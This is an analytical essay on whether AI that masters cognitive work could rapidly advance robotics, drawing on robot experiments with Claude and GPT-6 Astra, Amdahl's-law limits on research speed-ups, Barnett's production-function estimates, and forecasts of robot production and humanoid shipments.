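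Companies pay for robots when there is enough work to justify the cost. At Cooper's Brewery in Adelaide, driverless forklifts follow planned routes using lasers or floor markers, a fairly old technology that needs no general intelligence. In 2025 Clark similarly attributed the performance of an Amazon robot that stows items in a warehouse to specialised hardware and "carefully structuring your system around a few core tasks". An employer can therefore automate some physical work early by moving it to a place that suits robots, as commercial laundries do with towels, but other work, such as repairing a leak under someone's sink, can't be moved.

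## Whether AI that masters cognitive work could quickly solve robotics

A large part of robotics research is desk work. Once AI can do desk work, it might therefore improve robots so quickly that plumbers keep their jobs only a few years longer than programmers. This catch-up argument accepts that cognitive work will go first but denies that the gap will be long. It has three premises:

1. AI that can do all remote work can do the remote part of robotics research, such as reading papers, programming robots, planning experiments and analysing the results.
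2. The remote part is what limits progress in robotics.
3. Researchers can manage with few physical trials, because of better simulators, better use of existing video, or learning methods nearer to human efficiency.

The argument fails without the premise about trials, even if remote work is what limits progress today. Once AI does the remote work almost instantly, the trials will take up nearly all the remaining time.

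### Five routes from frontier models to robots

Amelia Michael describes how a catch-up could happen in *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), an essay that the think tank FAI published in August. A sufficiently advanced frontier model might:

- control a robot directly, which for a humanoid means adjusting the joints hundreds or thousands of times a second;
- make the higher-level decisions and call smaller control models for the movements, which Michael thinks is likely to come first;
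- build much more realistic simulators, for example by working out how friction behaves in a particular scene;
- work out from existing video what the people in it were doing with their hands, so that robots could learn from it;
- invent better training methods, or a new approach to robotics altogether.

Michael thinks anyone who extrapolates from current trends in robotics could miss such a change. Those trends mostly describe how robots improve as companies collect more data by teleoperation. If a new frontier model could build a nearly perfect simulator, a robotics company might train a far better robot soon after the model's release, with hardly any new recordings. Sartor and Thompson's curves imply that robots need enormous amounts of extra data, but they would then be a poor guide because the data would no longer have to come from real robots.

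Robotics companies mostly train their own models on their own data. They use a language-and-vision model to read instructions and recognise objects, and a small one is good enough. Physical Intelligence's π0 contains one with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix contains one with 7 billion. A new frontier model therefore doesn't usually make robots better.

Speed is another reason to keep these models small. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the largest version of Google's 2023 robot model RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran on four chips outside the robot, and produced only one to three commands a second. π0 takes 73 milliseconds to produce a full second of movement.

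Michael also points out that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, haven't yet sped up robotics dramatically. She takes this as possible evidence that robots need more real-world data. It also counts against the premise that remote work limits progress in robotics, since programming is a large part of that work. But coding agents became good so recently that much of their effect may not be visible yet.

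### Anthropic's robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested an easy version of the premise that AI can do the remote part of robotics. In August 2025, eight Anthropic researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, spent a day in a warehouse trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four, one that could use Claude and one that had only the internet.

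The teams first drove the robot with the manufacturer's controller. Then they had to connect a laptop to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser, and write their own program to drive the robot. Finally, they had to make it find and fetch the ball by itself.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team gave up on the easiest method after believing incorrect advice online, and the organisers gave them a hint when they still hadn't connected by lunch. The team without Claude was faster at writing its control program and at tracking the robot's position. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

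Anthropic had also checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but the model couldn't even connect to the robot.

Less than a year later, in the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands, but otherwise did not intervene. The times below are for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

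| Who did the work | Time | Compared with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | 37.7 times as long |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 18.9 times as long |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1 |

Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the faster human team. It also wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Anthropic hadn't specifically tried to improve Claude at robotics, so the improvement seems to have come from general progress.

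The human teams were beginners, though, and an experienced roboticist would have connected to the robot much sooner. Most of the tasks were ordinary software work involving a robot. Anthropic didn't ask Claude to train a policy that moves the robot's legs, which is much harder.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball, despite making the remote work 20 times faster. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back. People steering the robot by hand learned to do this with some practice, watching where the ball went and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to fetch autonomously, and Ilie and colleagues think current models very likely could too, with more time and some supporting software.

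### Coding agents with their own robots

A harder test is whether AI can run the whole cycle of robotics research, including the experiments. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a project of NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, gave coding agents up to eight two-armed robots for research.

People helped at the start of each task. An agent used a few minutes of recorded successes and failures to write a program that judged whether the robot had succeeded, then refined it using human feedback. Agents also wrote programs to put the objects back after each attempt. From then on, the agents worked without human help. An agent read papers, came up with a change to the training method, edited the code, tested the change on a robot and studied the results.

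The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into position, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes, and cutting a zip tie. Agents eventually produced policies that succeeded 99% of the time, though the robots could retry up to eight times within an attempt. On the pin task, the agents reached a 100% success rate sooner than a leading method that relies on human help. Their notes from that task helped other agents learn to fit a graphics card into its socket.

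This is good evidence that AI can do the remote part of some robotics research, including work beyond programming. The agents automated the resetting of scenes, which slows down robot learning when people do it by hand. But someone had already chosen the robots and the tasks, and a program could check the result of each task. Deciding which kind of robot hand is worth developing, for example, is a much less well-defined problem.

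The experiment also shows why the premise about physical trials matters. All three agents that Xiao and colleagues compared solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on a real robot. A simulated block slides the same way every time, whereas friction on a real table varies between attempts.

### The ceiling on faster research

*And then we get the robots*, an essay in Inference Magazine, argues that AI that masters cognitive work would not quickly solve robotics. An AI doing AI research can test a new training method entirely inside a computer, but one doing robotics research has to test its method on a robot, because friction and contact are hard to simulate. Physical trials cost money and take time, and adding more researchers doesn't make each trial faster.

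A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a robotics project takes ten months. Seven go on reading, programming and analysis, and three go on physical trials that nobody can shorten. Unlimited cognitive labour would reduce the seven months to almost nothing, but the project would still take three months:

10 months ÷ 3 months ≈ 3.3

So if trials take up 30% of a project's time, AI can make it at most 3.3 times faster. More generally, if the trials take up a share p of the time and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

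speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and they use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. With p at 30%, making the cognitive work 10 times faster gives a speed-up of 2.7, so nearly all the benefit arrives long before cognitive labour becomes unlimited. The ceiling depends heavily on the share that goes on trials:

| Share of time spent on trials that nobody can shorten | Highest possible speed-up |
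|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 30% | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 3% | 33 times |

At the past rate of progress that Anthropic estimated, robots would take 34 years to master half of the physical work they can't yet do. If all robotics research sped up 3.3 times, it would take about ten years, and if it sped up 10 times, about three and a half. Three and a half years would be a short gap between automating cognitive work and automating physical work by the standards of most forecasts.

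The 30% is only an example, and the real share is probably small for a new way of planning movements and large for a new kind of hand. The ceiling also assumes that the trials can't be shortened, but often they can. If automatic resets let robots run all 168 hours of the week instead of the 40 when people are there to run them, three months of trials would take about three weeks, and the ceiling would rise from 3.3 to 14.

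More robots help too, but less than one might hope. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, going from one robot and agent to eight cut the time for the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. Eight times as many robots made the research only 2.5 times faster. By the same formula, about 31% of the work gained nothing from the extra robots:

0.31 + 0.69/8 ≈ 0.4, and 1/0.4 = 2.5

That estimate is very approximate because it comes from two rounded numbers. But the robots were often idle while agents read results, wrote code or waited for the language model, and agents in the larger team spent more of their time summarising each other's work. Xiao and colleagues describe access to robots as the scarce resource in this kind of research. Even so, faster agents would help if robots sit idle while agents work, so the premise that cognitive work limits progress is at least partly right for experiments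 like these.

The argument that AI could quickly solve robotics is much less convincing for hardware. Inference Magazine points out that an average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 and the Shadow hand, advertised as the most advanced five-fingered hand in the world, only 4. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is paying for work on electronic skins and artificial muscles that might narrow the gap. AI could suggest materials and sensor layouts for these, but someone still has to make the skin and test whether it survives a month of hard use.

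A month-long wear test still takes a month with eight robots, but engineers can sometimes speed up the wear itself. Reflex, the Brooklyn company, wants its wires to survive 20 million bends, which could take almost two years in normal use. A machine that bent a wire ten times a second would reach that number in 23 days. But this test wouldn't show how two years of kitchen grease affects the wire, and if the wire broke on day 20, testing the next design would take another 23 days.

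### Doing without most of the trials

Better research could also reduce the number of trials needed. People who expect robotics to catch up quickly usually put most of their hope in simulation.

AI already helps to build simulators. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an experiment with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026. A researcher, Lingxiao Guo, gave the model camera footage and movement data from a real robot. It worked out the camera positions, rebuilt the scene in three dimensions, estimated physical properties, and put everything into a standard physics simulator. Doing this by hand is slow, so Astra could save researchers a lot of work. But it takes real trials to check whether the simulated objects slide and bend like the real ones.

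According to the Hindustan Times, Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics and a leader of the ENPIRE project, calls the usual result of relying on simulation the "blind gymnast" problem. The robot performs its routine well until it meets something that wasn't in the simulation, such as a kerb or a small child. Programmers can add random kerbs to the simulation. Some companies go further and train world models, which generate an interactive video of a whole scene, but these do badly in situations unlike their training data, so someone has to record more in the real world.

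A simulator doesn't have to be exact, though. OpenAI's robot hand could sometimes solve a real Rubik's Cube after being trained only in simulations with varied conditions. A much more capable AI might work out which variations matter and simulate only those.

Video is a less proven source. Wenli Xiao, the first-named researcher on the ENPIRE project, recorded a person doing a new task and gave the recording to OpenAI's coding software. Huxiu reports that Astra then got a robot arm to do the same task on the first attempt. The robotics companies Generalist and Skild showed in August that their own models could copy a task from one human demonstration. In all these cases, somebody filmed the demonstration for the robot. Learning from old YouTube clips would be harder, since nobody chose the camera angle to show the fingers.

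Even Figure, which says it taught a robot to navigate using only first-person video of people, seems to have collected the footage for that purpose. Michael notes this in a footnote and adds that the robot's movement control came from teleoperation and simulation.

People show that more efficient learning is possible, because they can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours. They draw on decades of experience with their own hands, but a future AI might get something similar from simulators and video.

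Current models don't yet learn like that. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let Astra study demonstrations of each task beforehand and write notes and small programs for itself, without further training. This raised its success rate on four simulated humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. The benefit shrank when the test differed from the demonstrations. On real robots, someone would first have to record the demonstrations, which the study found expensive.

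### Letting the model control the robot

All of this assumes that AI has to do research before robots improve. A reader objected in a comment on the Inference Magazine essay that this research might be unnecessary, because AI could operate existing robots the way human teleoperators do.

The objection assumes that an AI that masters remote work has also mastered teleoperation. A forecaster who counts teleoperation as physical work can say that AI will master contracts and code years before it can steer a gripper, and until recently the evidence supported that view. In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, its Mythos Preview was the best general-purpose model at moving a simulated robot arm directly, but it succeeded 5.5% of the time. Understanding Robots reports that a specialised robot model scored 86% on the same benchmark.

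Astra did much better about two months later. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a robot arm that costs about $150, gave it some paintbrushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra planned where to start, watched its progress through a camera, and produced a recognisable painting after five rounds. OpenAI hadn't designed the model to control robots, according to the Hindustan Times.

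One painting by the developer's own employee is weak evidence, but independent testers also saw a jump. Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates robot models, had a robot put a block into a bowl. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. Robocurve uses real robots because, as its profile at Y Combinator explains, models that look strong in simulation can do much worse in reality. (It also sells such tests.)

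Vasily Toropov of the data company Toloka gives a first-hand account of a similar test in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (2026). Astra had to pick the right object while controlling a two-armed robot from camera images. Toropov reports that it succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Astra evidently did better when it controlled the movements itself, since choosing from a list of ready-made movements gave a success rate of 25%, even on an easier test.

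Each attempt cost about $5 in computing. A human packer costs $49,000 a year, so $5 pays for nearly 13 minutes of work, and a person could pick far more than one object in that time.

In a much broader study, the joint research team tested Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks and eight kinds of real robot set-up, including a humanoid. Given demonstrations and up to ten times the usual number of steps, Astra beat the best published results by wide margins and nearly solved several benchmarks. On RoboDojo, a difficult test with robot arms, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, to 81.9%. Astra often detected failed grasps and tried something else.

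Tests on real robots showed how much the simulation results depended on repeated attempts. A simulated robot can retry as often as the rules allow, but a real one may wear out its motors, spill something or endanger someone nearby. Astra did well at picking up objects from a table but badly at handling cloth, making precise contact and completing long tasks. It also failed to keep track of changes it had made, such as opening a refrigerator door.

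Astra is also very slow. It pauses for seconds between movements, and the scene may have changed by the time it acts. When someone had it directly control a four-legged robot's walking at 50 commands a second, the run lasted only five seconds, according to Huxiu. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra won't "just take over everything" in robotics, partly because it reacts slowly. Astra is also too large to run on the robot itself, so the robot would need a smaller model in case it lost its connection.

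### A slow model with a fast helper

Michael's prediction that frontier models would first call smaller control models already looks right. Physical Intelligence's model, π0.5, proposed movements, and the joint team had Astra review and correct them. This worked much better than either model alone, though having Astra check everything was expensive. On the real humanoid, a fast controller handled balance and Astra decided what the robot should do.

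*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robotics company Galbot, reports more modest results. Astra and π0.5 together succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of RoboDojo. Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a multi-fingered hand when it controlled them directly. It navigated better, following spoken-style directions to the right place 92% of the time.

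These results weaken one of Michael's caveats, that robotics is only loosely tied to frontier models. She published it on 17 August, before Astra came out on 3 September. If companies now build robots around a frontier model and a small fast controller, each new frontier release could improve robots already in use. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks a single large model might eventually replace both.

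Speed and cost may not hold this back for long, since engineers can make models smaller and chips faster without collecting robot data, but contact is a different kind of problem. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics lab Pantograph, told the Hindustan Times that robots will be able to assemble copies of themselves in less than two years. He argues that existing AI is smart enough to chain dexterous acts together once a robot can perform each one reliably. Astra's results only partly support the claim about chaining, given the refrigerator door, and nobody has yet shown reliable dexterity.

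In the same round of tests, Astra put the block in the bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. If a person operating the same arm could fit the piece, a better model could learn to do it too, perhaps within a release or two. If a person couldn't, the arm or its controls might need improving first, and engineers would have to build and test the new parts.

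## What automating only cognitive work would do to output and to robot production

If AI masters cognitive work several years before robots master physical work, the economy will spend those years with abundant, cheap software labour and a human workforce about the same size as before. How much richer people could become in that time depends on how far cognitive labour can substitute for scarce physical labour. This also affects how long the gap lasts, because high pay for physical work gives investors a reason to build robots.

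In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett used a simple model to estimate the effect on output. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the tasks in the O*NET database as remote or not, which gave him his figure of 34%. He then calculated the effect of AI supplying 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work as people do now.

### Barnett's production function

A production function relates an economy's output to what goes into it. Barnett uses a standard one:

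Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is the amount of remote work, N is the amount of non-remote work, and A is general productivity. The weight on remote work, α, is 0.34. The last parameter, ρ, determines the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily one kind of work can replace the other:

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

If σ is below 1, the scarcer kind of work limits output. If it is above 1, a large supply of one kind can mostly make up for a lack of the other. Barnett illustrates the difference with farming and textiles. Machines made farming far more productive, but it has shrunk to 1–2% of US output. Power looms made cloth much cheaper to produce, and textiles grew into a major part of Britain's economy. Remote work would shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, if σ is below 1, and grow, as textiles did, if σ is above 1.

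To work through his two cases, set A, R and N to 1, so that output also starts at 1. Barnett assumes that about half of the displaced remote workers move to non-remote jobs. That adds 17% of the workforce to the 66% already there:

(66 + 17) ÷ 66 ≈ 1.26

In his pessimistic case σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

However large R gets, the best it can do is reduce 0.34/R to zero. Output then reaches its ceiling:

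1.26 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.9

In his optimistic case σ is 10 and ρ is 0.9. With 100 times as much remote work,

Y = (0.34 × 100^0.9 + 0.66 × 1.26^0.9)^(1/0.9) ≈ 31

The figures 1.9 and 31 are calculated from Barnett's assumptions. He reports the results more loosely, as a doubling of US output in the pessimistic case and growth of more than tenfold in the optimistic one, which he thinks is more likely. Over a decade, a doubling requires about 7% growth a year, and a tenfold increase requires more than 25%.

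Much of the gain in the pessimistic case comes from displaced workers taking up physical work. If none did, output could rise only about 1.5 times.

### Can cheap thinking replace scarce hands?

The answer depends heavily on σ, and Barnett's evidence for a high value comes partly from the pandemic. Roughly a third of American workers began working from home in 2020, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Millions of people stopped working in the same months, which might explain most of the fall. Barnett infers that remote work can replace in-person work fairly easily.

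People who went home to work during the pandemic mostly kept doing the same jobs. An accountant working at her kitchen table didn't replace anyone's physical work, and nurses and warehouse staff still had to go in. The pandemic therefore showed that a lot of office work could be done remotely, but it didn't show how easily remote work can substitute for physical work, which is what σ measures.

Barnett acknowledges this reading but says it makes little difference, since automating a larger share of the economy would also have a very large effect. However, it greatly changes the size of the effect. With σ at 0.5 and half the displaced workers changing jobs, remote work would have to make up 75% of the economy before automating it could raise output tenfold. Barnett fitted the model to American data and got a σ of 12.9, but he advises taking it with "a huge grain of salt".

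His other evidence concerns skilled and unskilled workers, whom he uses as rough stand-ins for remote and non-remote ones. He cites a review of 682 published estimates, which suggests a σ of about 4 after correcting for publication bias. Havránek's published paper, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*, also gives a mean of 4, with a lower bound of 2. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, an earlier draft by the same team (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues), drew on 729 estimates and put the American figure between 0.6 and 0.9. The two versions fall on opposite sides of 1, so the result evidently depends a lot on how researchers make the corrections.

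The table puts each value into Barnett's model with 100 times as much remote work.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Output compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Food and other goods, Barnett's pessimistic stand-in | 1.9 times |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Skilled and unskilled workers, earlier draft | 2.3 to 4.4 times |
| 2 | Skilled and unskilled workers, published lower bound | 17 times |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled workers, published mean | 26 times |
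| 10 | Barnett's optimistic case | 31 times |

Skill is also a poor proxy for whether a job can be done remotely. Electricians are skilled but can't work from home, while many call-centre workers without degrees can.

A more basic problem is that, in the optimistic case, the formula gives output 30 times today's even when N is zero and nobody does physical work such as growing food or running power stations. Barnett doesn't set N to zero, but a hundredfold increase in remote work is also far outside anything economists have measured. People make the easy substitutions first, such as a phone call for a clinic visit, and what remains is harder to replace. So σ probably falls as remote work becomes more abundant, but the model holds it constant.

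Many jobs also combine remote and physical tasks. By Barnett's own classification, the five most important tasks are all remote in only about 13% of occupations. A roofer's quote, for example, is worth nothing unless someone fixes the roof. If design and paperwork make up 30% of the cost of a house, free cognitive labour lowers the cost by at most 30%, and bricklayers' time still limits how many houses the builder can put up. Better planning saves a limited amount of physical labour, such as when a good diagnosis spares a mechanic the wrong repair.

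According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, an AI boom without robots "fizzles out" once everyone has a hundred experts checking every small decision. Another AI chip would then earn less than it costs to make.

Digital workers also depend on physical work. Barnett assumes each one needs 10^14 FLOP per second, the speed Moravec estimated for the human brain. Ten billion such workers would need about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 175 gigawatts, more than a third of what American power stations generate on average. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but people would still have to build the data centres and connect them to the grid.

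All this makes values of σ near or below 1 more plausible than Barnett allows, at least for the largest increases in remote work. Even at those values, cognitive automation alone could double output, which would be extraordinary for any rich country.

### People working under AI direction

Barnett's formula also implies what would happen to the pay of physical workers, if pay follows what one more worker adds to output. Their wages would change by a factor of (Y/N)^(1/σ):

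- with σ at 0.5, (1.9 ÷ 1.26)² ≈ 2.3
- with σ at 10, (31 ÷ 1.26)^0.1 ≈ 1.4

So employers have the strongest reason to buy robots if cognitive automation raises output least. If wages rose to 2.3 times their current level, a robot system that now costs five times as much as a welder would cost only about twice as much, provided its price didn't rise.

Building those robots takes physical work, which people would have to do at first. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research institute Forethought, describes three stages. In the first, AI directs human labourers, which the essay argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the labourers in fully autonomous factories. With today's physical technology, the whole system of factories and machines could copy itself about once a year. In the third, very small machines build things to order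 at close to the physical limits.

In AI-directed labour, an AI guides a person through physical work, much as a teleoperator guides a robot. For example, an AI watching through a headset camera could talk a former accountant through wiring a motor. This avoids the problem of building dexterous robot hands, because the accountant uses their own.

Whether it could raise output tenfold is much less clear. If half the displaced remote workers moved to physical jobs, there would be 1.26 times as many physical workers, so each would have to produce about eight times as much:

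10 ÷ 1.26 ≈ 8

Better instructions would save people from mistakes and from waiting for an expert, and AI could keep machines running through the night. But a beginner with perfect instructions would still have to lay bricks one at a time. An eightfold gain would also take a lot more machinery, which people would have to build.

### An economy that builds its own workers

The most detailed estimate of the next stage comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's input-output tables, which record how much each of 402 industries buys from the others (for example, how much electricity, ore and machining go into making aluminium). It also uses tables of the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

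From these figures one can work out how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the labour:

1. Add the robots and chips that replace workers to the list of things each industry needs.
2. Work out how much of everything the economy uses up in a year of production, including worn-out equipment.
3. Put everything left over into more mines, factories, power stations and robots, in the proportions that allow the fastest growth.

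Binder finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff many more factories. If half of output went to consumption, the robot economy would still double every 20 months.

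He measures physical output, not its market value, and uses the production methods of 2017. Better methods would make growth faster. A separate, more conservative model from Epoch AI, which 80,000 Hours summarises, predicts that the economy would grow 30% a year once a general-purpose robot costs under $10,000, doubling in a little over two and a half years.

Getting started would take longer, because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. The prices of physical goods rise at first because investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might work in factories during the boom than do now.

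Binder's result depends on robots that can do nearly all physical work. He argues that they would follow from AI that can do every remote job, since jobs like animation and mechanical engineering already demand spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He also says hardware isn't the bottleneck, pointing out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with cloth and puzzle pieces is a reason to doubt that such robots would follow quickly. Yearly doubling is better read as an estimate of growth once they exist.

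He argues that output can still grow greatly if a few tasks always need people, because people freed from other tasks can do them. If robots can do all but one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Anthropic estimates that tasks robots can't do in any setting take up about 12% of US working time, so by the same reasoning output could grow about eightfold if machines did everything else. If people also did the tasks that robots can do only in a purpose-built workplace, the human share would be 35% and output could grow about threefold.

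### Turning car factories into robot factories

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, looks at the robots themselves. He starts from a price of about $100,000 and production of perhaps 10,000 a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. Ten doublings multiply production by about 1,000 and cut the price to around $10,000:

$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700

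A $10,000 robot that works nonstop for three years costs about 40 cents an hour. Maintenance roughly doubles that, and electricity adds 3 cents. Todd expects the cost of running the AI, initially as much as $10 an hour, to become negligible within six years, bringing the total to under $1 an hour.

The price depends heavily on the 20% figure. Todd notes that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. After ten doublings, the price would be about $60,000 at 5% and about $600 at 40%.

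To estimate how many robots the world could make, Todd compares their weight with that of cars:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot × 50% ≈ 840 million robots

Todd rounds this to a billion a year and thinks car makers might reach that rate in under five years, since they switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War. If they couldn't convert their factories, and robot production doubled every year from 10,000, it would take 17 years to reach a billion. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the process 2 to 10 times faster.

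Weight is a poor guide to what a factory can make, because a press that stamps car doors can't produce a wrist joint. Floor space gives a much lower figure. According to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year. Agility Robotics' humanoid factory makes only about 150 to 500 robots a year so far, but it would make about 0.09 per square foot if it reached 60% of its target of 10,000 a year. Converting every car factory in the world would therefore yield

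90 million × 0.09 ÷ 0.1 = 81 million robots a year,

a tenth of Todd's figure. The 80,000 Hours article gives a wider range, from 100 million to a billion.

Denain and Rivière then ask which parts would run out. Cameras, batteries and bearings wouldn't, because other industries already use them in enormous numbers. The tightest constraint is precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Their typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year:

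3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

That would use up the entire supply, leaving none for other machines. Hands with many joints would need far more reducers. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies adopted it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to create huge demand. Suppliers can expand production of reducers because these parts don't need the extreme precision of computer chips. China can build a factory in 6 to 9 months. Western countries usually need two years or more, though they can refit a car plant in 6 to 10 months. By the end of 2030, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

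Even 10 million robots would do only a small part of the world's physical work, because billions of people do physical jobs. If each robot worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed, together they would replace about 8 million people on eight-hour shifts, or 25 million at full human speed. If production then doubled every year, it would take almost seven more years to reach a billion robots a year.

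These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, without help from robots or superintelligence. People who expect AI to run it predict much shorter timelines. A commenter in the forum discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guessed that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. By Denain and Rivière's figures, that rate would require about 2,000 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

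*AI 2027* is a scenario built around the arrival of an automated programmer in 2027. The 80,000 Hours article counts it among the fast scenarios, in which AI research speeds itself up for 3 to 12 months and an accelerating industrial expansion follows. In the slower scenarios, the same changes take 5 to 20 years.

Tesla is now trying a conversion like the one Todd describes. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that the company took 46 days to clear the line that built its Model S and Model X cars. Tesla has begun making its Optimus humanoid there. The line is meant to produce a million robots a year, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says the hands are still the hardest part of the design. According to the Russian news report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), the company still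 has about 10,000 components and production parts to debug and expects to need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week.

### How many robots companies have shipped

Estimates of the number of humanoid robots vary. The research firm Omdia counted more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 produced that year in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*. Figures for the first half of 2026 are higher than most of those for all of 2025, ranging from about 19,100 in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) to nearly 25,000 from the market-research firm IDC, as reported in Sellers' *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026).

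Counterpoint Research's latest count is more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the year so far, as reported in Chinese by IT之家 in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Counterpoint had put 2025 shipments at 16,000 and projected more than 50,000 for 2026. If that projection is right, shipments are doubling about every seven months.

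Most of these robots aren't replacing workers. IDC estimates that about 70% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes 13% of shipments to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, together around 4,000 robots. TechNode, however, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. The discrepancy may come mainly from different definitions of "commercial", which could include companies that rent out dancing robots.

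In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research had earlier expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027. That would require a very rapid change, because in the third quarter of 2026 most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, and factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

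Sales figures don't yet support Todd's cost curve. According to CGTN (2026), IDC put 2025 revenue from humanoids at about $440 million for roughly 18,000 robots, or about $24,000 each. In the first half of 2026 the average rose to about $29,600, even though shipments were running at nearly three times the 2025 rate, which on Todd's curve should have lowered costs by more than a quarter. Buyers may have chosen larger models, so the average is weak evidence about the price of any one robot.

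Company targets have been a bad guide to production. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Tesla planned to make 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. By Omdia's count, it shipped a few hundred at most in 2025. Its high-volume line started only in the autumn of 2026. Bank of America's prediction of 18,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in 2025, reported in the same article, was about right. Chinese companies made most of the robots shipped that year.

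### Magnets, electricity and permission

Binder doesn't think a shortage of minerals would stop the expansion. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would hardly slow growth. He expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

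This argument is reasonable for the long run but less reassuring for the first few years, when a shortage of one cheap part can delay a whole robot. Tesla already has trouble getting rare-earth magnets because of Chinese export limits. A reader commenting on Todd's essay argued that factories usually stop because they run short of materials, not floor space, and that a car plant depends on several layers of suppliers spread across a region. The reader thought moving humanoid robots from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

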